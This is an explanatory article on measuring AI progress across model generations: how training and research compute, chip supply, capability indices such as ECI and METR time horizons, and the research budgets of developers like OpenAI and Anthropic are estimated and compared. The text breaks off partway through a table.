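# How growth in compute and research spending affects comparisons of AI progress between model generations

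## What is being compared when two model generations are compared

Large language models are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to write, answer questions and do work on a computer. Developers release them in numbered series, and journalists, investors and policymakers often judge the pace of AI progress by comparing successive models in a series. Those models rarely have equal budgets. The cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold a year, according to the *Trends in AI* dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field. A newer model therefore usually reflects a bigger effort as well as newer ideas.

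OpenAI's GPT series is the usual example. OpenAI (2020) opened its GPT-3 models to outside developers on June 11, 2020. GPT-4 followed about 33 months later, on March 14, 2023 (Willison, 2023), and GPT-5 another 29 months after that, on August 7, 2025 (*Introducing GPT-5*, 2025). GPT-6 Astra launched about 13 months later, on September 3, 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The calendar time between two releases is the release gap. By that measure OpenAI has sped up a lot, but the gap doesn't measure what OpenAI spent between releases or how much better each model was than the last.

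The gaps between releases are also less definite than they look. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, in the newsletter Obsolete, counts 34 months before GPT-4 because it starts from May 2020. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, then released it first to a limited set of organizations. OpenAI also spent a good part of the wait for GPT-4 building infrastructure. It spent two years rebuilding its training software, designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's Azure cloud business, and trained GPT-3.5 as a test run of the new system. It then took six months to align GPT-4 (to make it follow instructions and stay within limits).

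A model generation is a step in a developer's numbered series, and the developer decides when to move to the next number. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Obsolete argues that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to the reasoning model it announced in December 2024. If it had, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have been about 21 months instead of 29, even though the underlying research and hardware would have been the same.

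### What goes in

"Compute" means computing work, which analysts count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a released model's final training run, including both pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. The developer then refines the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct answers to hard problems. Epoch AI's illustrative figures for GPT-4.5 are about $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training, so the model's training compute is all the FLOP bought with the combined $202 million.

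Experimental compute covers trial runs, data generation and any other research outside the final training run. For example, before GPT-4 was finished, OpenAI trained small models with one ten-thousandth of its compute to forecast how well the full run would go. Training and experimental compute together make up research compute.

Training compute and experimental compute can be hard to separate. GPT-3.5 was both a product and a test run for GPT-4. A large model may also generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. If training compute means only the final run, it should not, because generating the data counts as experimental compute and the larger model's training counts only toward the larger model. This keeps the accounting simple, but it makes some small models look as if they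 took less compute than they did.

Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses when it runs, whether to answer a customer or to complete a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have lately improved results by letting models use more of it on intermediate steps before they answer. The same model can therefore score higher with more inference compute, which complicates any comparison in which the newer model used more than the older one.

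Better methods are another kind of input. They raise algorithmic efficiency, which describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. After a threefold gain, a developer needs one third as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that the post-training techniques behind reasoning models let a developer match the $202 million model for $22 million, with $20 million spent on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. This is a gain of roughly nine times. Epoch AI calls the estimate rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the experiments that developers needed to find and tune the techniques.

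Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, so it combines hardware and methods in one number. Suppose a new model uses ten times the training compute of an old one, and methods have become three times as efficient. Its effective compute is thirty times the old model's, meaning that a developer with the old methods would have needed thirty times the old compute to match the new model. Effective compute has every weakness of the efficiency estimate, so if the efficiency gain is ninefold on one test and threefold on another, the model has no single effective compute.

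### What comes out

Standard benchmarks with fixed questions are poor tools for comparing several generations of models because each has a maximum score. Obsolete reports that on HumanEval, a set of coding exercises, GPT-3 scored 0 percent, GPT-4 scored 67 percent and GPT-5 scored 93.4 percent. Only 33 points remained after GPT-4, so GPT-5 could not have repeated the 67-point gain, however capable it was.

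The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the ceiling by stitching many benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the underlying work, which researchers at Google DeepMind funded and joined, as an early attempt. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

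expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The fit estimates all three together from test scores alone. Because it doesn't use release dates or compute, analysts can compare ECI with compute without circular reasoning.

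A point of ECI is an arbitrary unit. Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is one twentieth of the distance between them. How much a one-point gain raises a benchmark score depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's worked example uses two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a steeper slope of 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

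Epoch AI treats the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The equal spacing comes from the formula, much as the spacing of IQ points comes from how psychologists construct the test. A different curve could fit the same scores while stretching one end of the scale, so a modest bend in the ECI trend is weaker evidence than it appears on a chart. Scores also shift a little as Epoch AI adds data, and developers can inflate their scores by tuning models to popular benchmarks.

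The other common measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced it as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR first estimates how long each task takes skilled people, mostly by paying them to attempt it. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

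A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model itself works. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original task set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, and an experienced employee who already knew the project would often be faster.

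When the horizon doubles, the model can complete tasks twice as long at the same success rate. An increase from four minutes to eight counts as much as one from four hours to eight. The measured horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. When METR (2026) enlarged and revised its set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes with no change in the model. METR has since corrected a fitting mistake, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

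The two measures can be roughly compared. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the index's recent trend of 14 points a year would equal nearly three doublings a year, though the rate may have changed since then.

### The arithmetic of growth

Analysts express growth as a yearly factor, a doubling time, or orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, and each can be converted into the others. If something grows by a factor of g in twelve months, its doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log g, and it grows by log₁₀ g orders of magnitude a year. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten. For example, growth by a factor of 5 a year is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

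| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Cost of training them (Epoch AI) | 3.5 | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| Time horizon of frontier models, 2019–2025 (METR) | 3.6 | 196 days | 0.56 |

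Growth factors multiply, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. If a developer spends 3.5 times as much and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, it gets 3.5 × 1.49, or about 5.2, times the compute. Adding the percentages (250 percent more money and 49 percent more computing per dollar) wrongly gives growth of 299 percent, a factor of just under 4. Adding the base-10 logarithms of the two factors, 0.54 and 0.17, gives 0.71, and 10 to the power 0.71 is again roughly 5. Each logarithm's share of the total shows that about a quarter of the growth comes from better value in chips and three quarters from higher spending. The figures cover different periods, so the close match with the factor of 5 that Epoch AI measured is partly luck. Analysts use the same method to split progress between compute and algorithms.

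With growth expressed in orders of magnitude per year, multiplying the rate by the time between two releases also gives the expected growth in training compute. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, training compute grows by a factor of about 84 in 33 months and by a factor of less than 6 in 13 months. Two steps between consecutive version numbers could therefore differ this much in compute growth for a developer following the average trend.

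### Three questions in one

"Is progress slowing?" can mean that each generation improves less on the one before, that capability rises less per year, or that a given increase in inputs now produces a smaller improvement. People switch between these readings within a single argument, though the answers can differ. Here is an invented series of three models, A, B and C, scored on some index.

| | From A to B | From B to C | Is progress slowing? |
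|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in score | 30 points | 30 points | |
| Release gap | 36 months | 24 months | |
| Growth in research compute | 10-fold | 100-fold | |
| Gain per generation | 30 points | 30 points | No, it is steady |
| Gain per year | 10 points | 15 points | No, it is speeding up |
| Gain per tenfold increase in research compute | 30 points | 15 points | Yes, it has halved |

The gain per year matters most to someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do by a certain date, while the gain per generation matters mostly to a customer deciding whether to upgrade. The last row helps show what happens if budgets stop growing so fast. Suppose the developer of model C can raise its research compute only tenfold over the next two years, and each tenfold increase still brings 15 points. The next model then gains 7.5 points a year, half the previous pace, only because compute grew more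 slowly.

The term "diminishing returns" needs the same care. Even a constant gain of 30 points per tenfold increase in compute means a falling return on each dollar, because going from 10 units of compute to 100 takes ten times as many extra units as going from 1 to 10. A critic who says each step costs more than the last and a developer who says the trend is holding may therefore both be right.

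The comparison can also depend on which input is measured. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so by that measure GPT-5 was an improvement made with less input. But OpenAI's annual spending on research compute was projected to nearly double, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Both dollar figures are uncertain because Epoch AI built them from press reports of OpenAI's finances.

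## How the growth of compute is measured

AI developers publish little about the compute they use, so analysts estimate it from company accounts, electricity figures and technical reports. They measure it at three levels: all the AI chips sold in the world, the capacity available to one developer, and the compute used in one model's final training run. Comparing two model generations requires the compute of each final run, but developers of closed models now rarely publish it. Analysts then use the wider totals instead, which have grown at different rates.

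### Chips sold worldwide

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter but seldom the number of chips it sold, so Epoch AI estimates that number from the revenue. It takes Nvidia's data-center revenue, subtracts sales of networking equipment, and splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors about each one. It then divides each model's revenue by the model's average price to estimate how many chips were sold. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through a supplier, Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending on TPUs from Broadcom's accounts, and their price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on a single figure disclosed by Amazon for its estimate of Amazon's chips, and on outside analysts for Huawei's.

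Part of Epoch AI's estimate can be checked against shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The total is close, but the Blackwell count is about 15 percent too low, perhaps because Epoch AI assigned too much revenue to the older chips or set the Blackwell price too high. Blackwell chips are much faster, so undercounting them makes computing power seem to have grown more slowly than it did.

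To add up chips of different speeds, analysts use a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. (An 8-bit format stores each number in eight binary digits, which is less precise than longer formats but faster.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

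A chip's peak speed is a theoretical maximum, and raising it does little if the chip spends its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through a task in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Counting H100-equivalents therefore badly understates the growth in hardware capacity for that kind of work.

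Chips that Nvidia has sold may be in storage, in transit or waiting for installation. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if chips take three months to start running after they are sold, or about 12 million if they take six. Estimates of a developer's share of world compute depend on this delay, and there is little good evidence on how long it is.

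### Compute available to one developer

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use some of the chips their parent companies own. Analysts therefore can't tell from chip ownership alone how much compute each developer has available.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute from the power capacity of its data centers. OpenAI disclosed that this capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt can power about 690 of them. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s is equivalent to about 1,210 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year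 had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, with a short delay. After small corrections for rounding and other errors, it estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

The conversion from gigawatts to chips depends on what the gigawatts include. Epoch AI thinks they most likely cover only the computing equipment, but gives a one-in-ten chance that they also cover cooling and the building's other needs. In that case, OpenAI had fewer chips than the estimate implies.

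Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, when the power method gives 1.74 million and the spending method 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, they give 384,000 and 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 4.5-fold during 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method, which leaves a lot of doubt about the growth even if each estimate is reasonable for a single date.

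The evidence for other developers is weaker. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share of them |
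| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power estimate from OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share of them |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements and data-center analysis |

Epoch AI calculates the Google DeepMind figure by starting from about 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assuming that 69 percent were running, and assigning 46 percent of those to DeepMind. Google has disclosed only that about half of its AI computing went to its cloud business, which runs some DeepMind models. Epoch AI acknowledges that the rest of the split is largely guesswork. The Anthropic figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, who had an interest in hearing that a competitor was smaller. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are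 at two large sites near Memphis. The company has published details of both, and Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate the capacity of such sites.

At launch, these estimates from Epoch AI (2026) covered only the largest developers based in the United States. Leaving out Chinese companies probably excludes only a modest share of world compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which analyzes customs records and domestic production, finds that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

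All these totals include inference compute for customers, so they are larger than research compute and can grow at a different rate. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. If research's share fell from two thirds to half while total compute grew fourfold, research compute would have grown only threefold. Using OpenAI's total compute to measure its research input would therefore overstate how fast that input grew.

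### Compute used in one training run

When a developer discloses the hardware it used, the estimate is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI estimates it at 30 to 50 percent for typical large training runs. The chips run below peak speed because they are often idle until data arrives.

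Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, or about 990 trillion with the more precise 16-bit numbers. For this example, we assume that Meta used 16-bit numbers, reached 40 percent utilization and trained for 75 days.

- At peak speed, 16,000 chips perform 16,000 × 990 trillion, or 1.58 × 10¹⁹, operations a second.
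- At 40 percent utilization they perform 6.3 × 10¹⁸ a second.
- A run of 75 days lasts 6.48 million seconds.
- The total is 6.3 × 10¹⁸ × 6.48 million, or about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The result roughly agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that the model used around twice the training compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This doesn't confirm the assumptions, since a longer run at lower utilization would give the same total. With everything else fixed, 30 percent utilization gives 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 50 percent gives 5.1 × 10²⁵. Using the 8-bit speed by mistake would double the result.

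The number of chips is easy to get wrong when a developer announces a data center but not the details of a training run. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models there. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. An analyst who assumed Meta had used the full cluster would have overestimated the number of chips about threefold.

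Researchers can also calculate training compute from the design of the model. A language model has adjustable numbers called parameters, and its training text is split into words or pieces of words called tokens. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. This method avoids guesses about utilization and run length, but it requires the size of the model and of its training data, which developers of closed models often keep secret.

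The European Commission (2025) included both a hardware-based and an architecture-based method for estimating training compute in its guidelines for the EU's AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must count the compute they use to generate synthetic training data as well as the compute for the final training run. A company's total for the regulator could therefore be well above an analyst's estimate for the same model.

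If a developer discloses neither hardware nor model size, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark performance. These estimates are good enough for judging whether a model probably exceeds a legal threshold, but poor for measuring capability per unit of compute. An unusually efficient model scores well for its compute, so the method overestimates how much compute it used and makes it look no more efficient than other models.

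### How fast training compute has grown

In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still put the growth of compute since 2020 at 5-fold a year. The 90 percent interval in Epoch AI's July 2026 summary runs from 4-fold to 6-fold, and compounding widens that range. Over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, growth of 4-fold a year multiplies compute by about 29, and growth of 6-fold a year multiplies it by about 76.

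The rate also depends on which models analysts count and which start date they choose. Epoch AI tested this in 2024 with data up to May of that year.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable AI models | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1-fold |
| The ten largest at each point | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3-fold |
| The ten largest at each point | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2-fold |
| Notable language models | 2017 to 2024 | 9.5-fold |
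| The ten largest language models | mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0-fold |

The figure of 9.5 is so high because language models started out using far less compute than the largest AI systems of the time and caught up around 2020. After that, their compute could not keep growing as fast. A chart that starts in 2017 will therefore show a sharp slowdown around the release of GPT-3, even though the compute used by the largest AI systems as a whole kept growing at roughly its previous pace.

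The same study tested the trend by projecting forward from GPT-3. If compute grew 4-fold a year, the largest model would have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time GPT-4 came out, and if it grew 5-fold, 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two. In its July 2026 summary, Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. This is near the bottom of the 4-to-6-fold range, partly because GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020.

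It is much harder to tell whether the trend has continued since then. Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025, and the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not disclosed their training compute. The 5-fold figure is an average over a period that began in 2020, so it could stay near 5 for some time after the largest training runs start growing faster or slower. It cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra used five times as much compute as the models of a year earlier.

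### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI measured each contribution by fitting a separate growth trend to the ten largest models over time, starting in 2018. The table gives ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Range | Share of total growth |
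|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | About two fifths |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | About a third |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | About a quarter |

The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the three factors. Multiplied together, the factors give 3.6-fold growth, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. The figures differ because some models lack data on some factors. Among models with data on all three, the combined growth is 4.3-fold. Utilization may also have improved by about 10 percent a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

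The split changes a little with the choice of models. The number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth if the analysis covers only the five largest models instead of ten. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)*, which compiled data on more than 500 systems, likewise attributes the growth of training compute mainly to larger machines, some with more than 100,000 chips.

Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the length of the training run, grew about 2.6-fold a year. About a quarter of the growth in training compute came from each chip doing more work per hour. The rest came from using more chip-hours, which developers pay for whether they own or rent the chips.

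Using a larger compute budget can take a longer training run, which adds to the gap between releases unless the developer shortens other work or does more of it in parallel. If run length grows 1.53-fold a year, a run that took three months would take seven months two years later. Run length can't keep growing at that rate for long, because a model would be out of date before its training ended.

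### Why training compute can outgrow the supply of chips

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. By contrast, the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, though this is only one supplier in one quarter, and such jumps are common when a new chip arrives.

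Average growth looks much faster when 2023 is included. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months (2026)*, a summary of Epoch AI's data from January, gives 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022. The total stock of chips can also grow faster than sales for a while after sales surge. Suppose companies bought 100 units of computing power in 2023 and already had 20. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock goes from 120 to 370 to 995. It triples in 2024 and grows 2.7-fold in 2025, and its growth rate gradually settles at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025.

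Even so, a stock that triples each year seems to leave no room for training runs that grow fivefold. The two rates are compatible because one run uses only a small part of the world's chips:

training compute = world capacity × developer's share × share given to the run × length of the run

If world capacity triples each year, the other factors together need to grow only 1.67-fold a year for training compute to grow fivefold. Training runs have historically lengthened 1.53-fold a year, which could account for most of that growth. These figures come from different periods, so this is only a rough estimate.

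A developer can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which raised its share to an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the chips in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent, and the five developers in the table above probably had less than half in total. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined 20 percent, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock triples each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can't grow faster than the supply of chips for long.

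Developers have even more room to enlarge a training run by giving it a greater share of their chips. At 40 percent utilization with 8-bit numbers, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in about four days. No developer would train that way, since the chips are spread over many sites and most are serving customers or running experiments. But a company with that much capacity can make its next run several times larger by moving existing chips from other work. Individual sites are also growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

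The final training run's share of a developer's compute can also fall. GPT-5 was probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold that year. A change in the size of final runs therefore doesn't reliably show how a developer's total compute has changed, or vice versa. Leading developers have kept adding capacity quickly in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, but neither company has disclosed how much of the added capacity went into the final runs of its newest models.

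## How research budgets are measured and adjusted for prices

Developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, but financial accounts have recently become available for several of them. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In June a journalist obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, and in October Anthropic filed a public S-1, the prospectus a US company must give investors before it sells them shares. Research budgets are now easier to measure than training compute. They are still hard to compare, because people use "AI spending" for very different sums and a dollar doesn't buy the same amount of research every year.

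### Four sums that are easy to confuse

The largest spending figure is the cloud companies' capital expenditure, which covers buildings, chips and other long-lived assets. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together spent $230 billion on these in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, about 4 percent as much.

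Cloud companies build for all their customers, so their capital expenditure is a poor guide to any one developer's budget. Axios (2026) noted in *AI's compute wars* that some of the money goes toward future capacity, such as data-center leases and power contracts, or toward maintaining existing systems. The five companies' capital expenditure also grew much more slowly than the compute spending of OpenAI or Anthropic, rising 2.2-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Adding the two kinds of spending together would count some chips twice. If Microsoft builds a data center and OpenAI rents it, the same chips appear first in Microsoft's capital expenditure and later in OpenAI's compute bill.

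The other three sums are a single developer's total spending on compute, its spending on research compute, and the cost of one final training run. These amounts can differ widely, as they did at OpenAI in 2024.

| Sum | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Total compute bill | About $6.7 billion |
| Research compute | About $5 billion |
| Final runs of all the models it released | About $500 million |
| Final run of GPT-4.5 alone | About $200 million (illustrative) |

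The first figure follows from the second because roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending that year went to inference, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Dwarkesh cites in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. Someone could defend either $5 billion or $200 million as the amount OpenAI spent on training, a 25-fold difference.

Epoch AI took OpenAI's total compute spending from press reports and made its own estimate of the cost of the final training runs. It counted models that OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, because spending on a model comes some months before its release. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so its cloud bill covered nearly all its compute. Beyond the final runs, $4.5 billion went to experimental compute, some of it for models that OpenAI never released.

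### How much of research compute goes to final runs

OpenAI in 2024 might have been a special case, so Denain and Wu (2026) made the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Both companies stated their research compute spending in their listing documents, and both publish most of their models, which makes it easier to estimate what their final training runs cost.

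| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

To put a price on a final run, Denain and Wu convert its operations into hours of chip time and multiply by a rental price:

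cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Meta's Llama 3 405B, the earlier example, used 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at 40 percent utilization, which comes to about 29 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At that price, Meta would have paid $43 million to $86 million to rent the chips. At 20 percent utilization, the run would take twice as many chip-hours and cost twice as much.

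Utilization is the weakest part of the estimate. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating answers uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu give a range of 5 to 20 percent utilization for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. The lower range would make the stage two to five times as expensive as the higher one.

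MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on one family of video models, Hailuo. The estimate for Hailuo 02 alone runs from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The total of $141 million for twelve months may itself be too low, since a separate Epoch AI breakdown of company costs gives MiniMax $142 million of research compute for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent a smaller share on final runs than the table suggests. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its research figure covers only rented compute and excludes the hardware it owned.

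These are final runs' shares of spending, and their shares of operations are probably higher, because experiments fail, wait for one another and need debugging, which leaves chips idle more often than in a final run. For example, if final runs take 10 percent of the money and reach 40 percent utilization, while everything else reaches 20 percent, final runs perform about 18 percent of the operations.

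A developer behind the leaders might spend more of its budget on final training runs, because it can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train on them. If so, MiniMax benefited from research that Anthropic paid for, and no measure of MiniMax's own budget would include that spending.

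Even with these doubts, the final run is a small enough part of research compute that its cost can mislead anyone comparing two generations. If final runs use 10 percent of a developer's research compute, and the developer triples that amount while keeping all other research compute constant, the total rises by only 20 percent.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

Zitron (2026) published the first details of OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times then verified them. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports that research and development cost OpenAI $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, a 2.5-fold increase. These figures are larger than spending on research compute because they include other costs, such as researchers' pay.

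The accounts also allow a rough test of Epoch AI's projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. OpenAI's research and development spending that year included $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. If most of this bought compute, the projection was too low, and OpenAI's research compute more than doubled during the year.

OpenAI's losses are a poor measure of its spending. It lost $39 billion in 2025, more than the $34 billion it spent, because accounting rules required a charge of about $30 billion when the value of its investors' rights went up. Exame's *Por que a OpenAI, do ChatGPT, perdeu US$ 39 bilhões* (2026), following the Financial Times, puts the loss at $8 billion without that charge and other noncash costs, including employees' stock and computing credits from Microsoft. The credits still belong in a research budget, since OpenAI could use them to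 run experiments just as it could use cash.

Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and had reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. The growth was uneven. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts spending at $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 total, which implies that spending rose more than fivefold in 2024.

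The total compute bill includes both research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* separates the two as far as the figures in the prospectus allow.

| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
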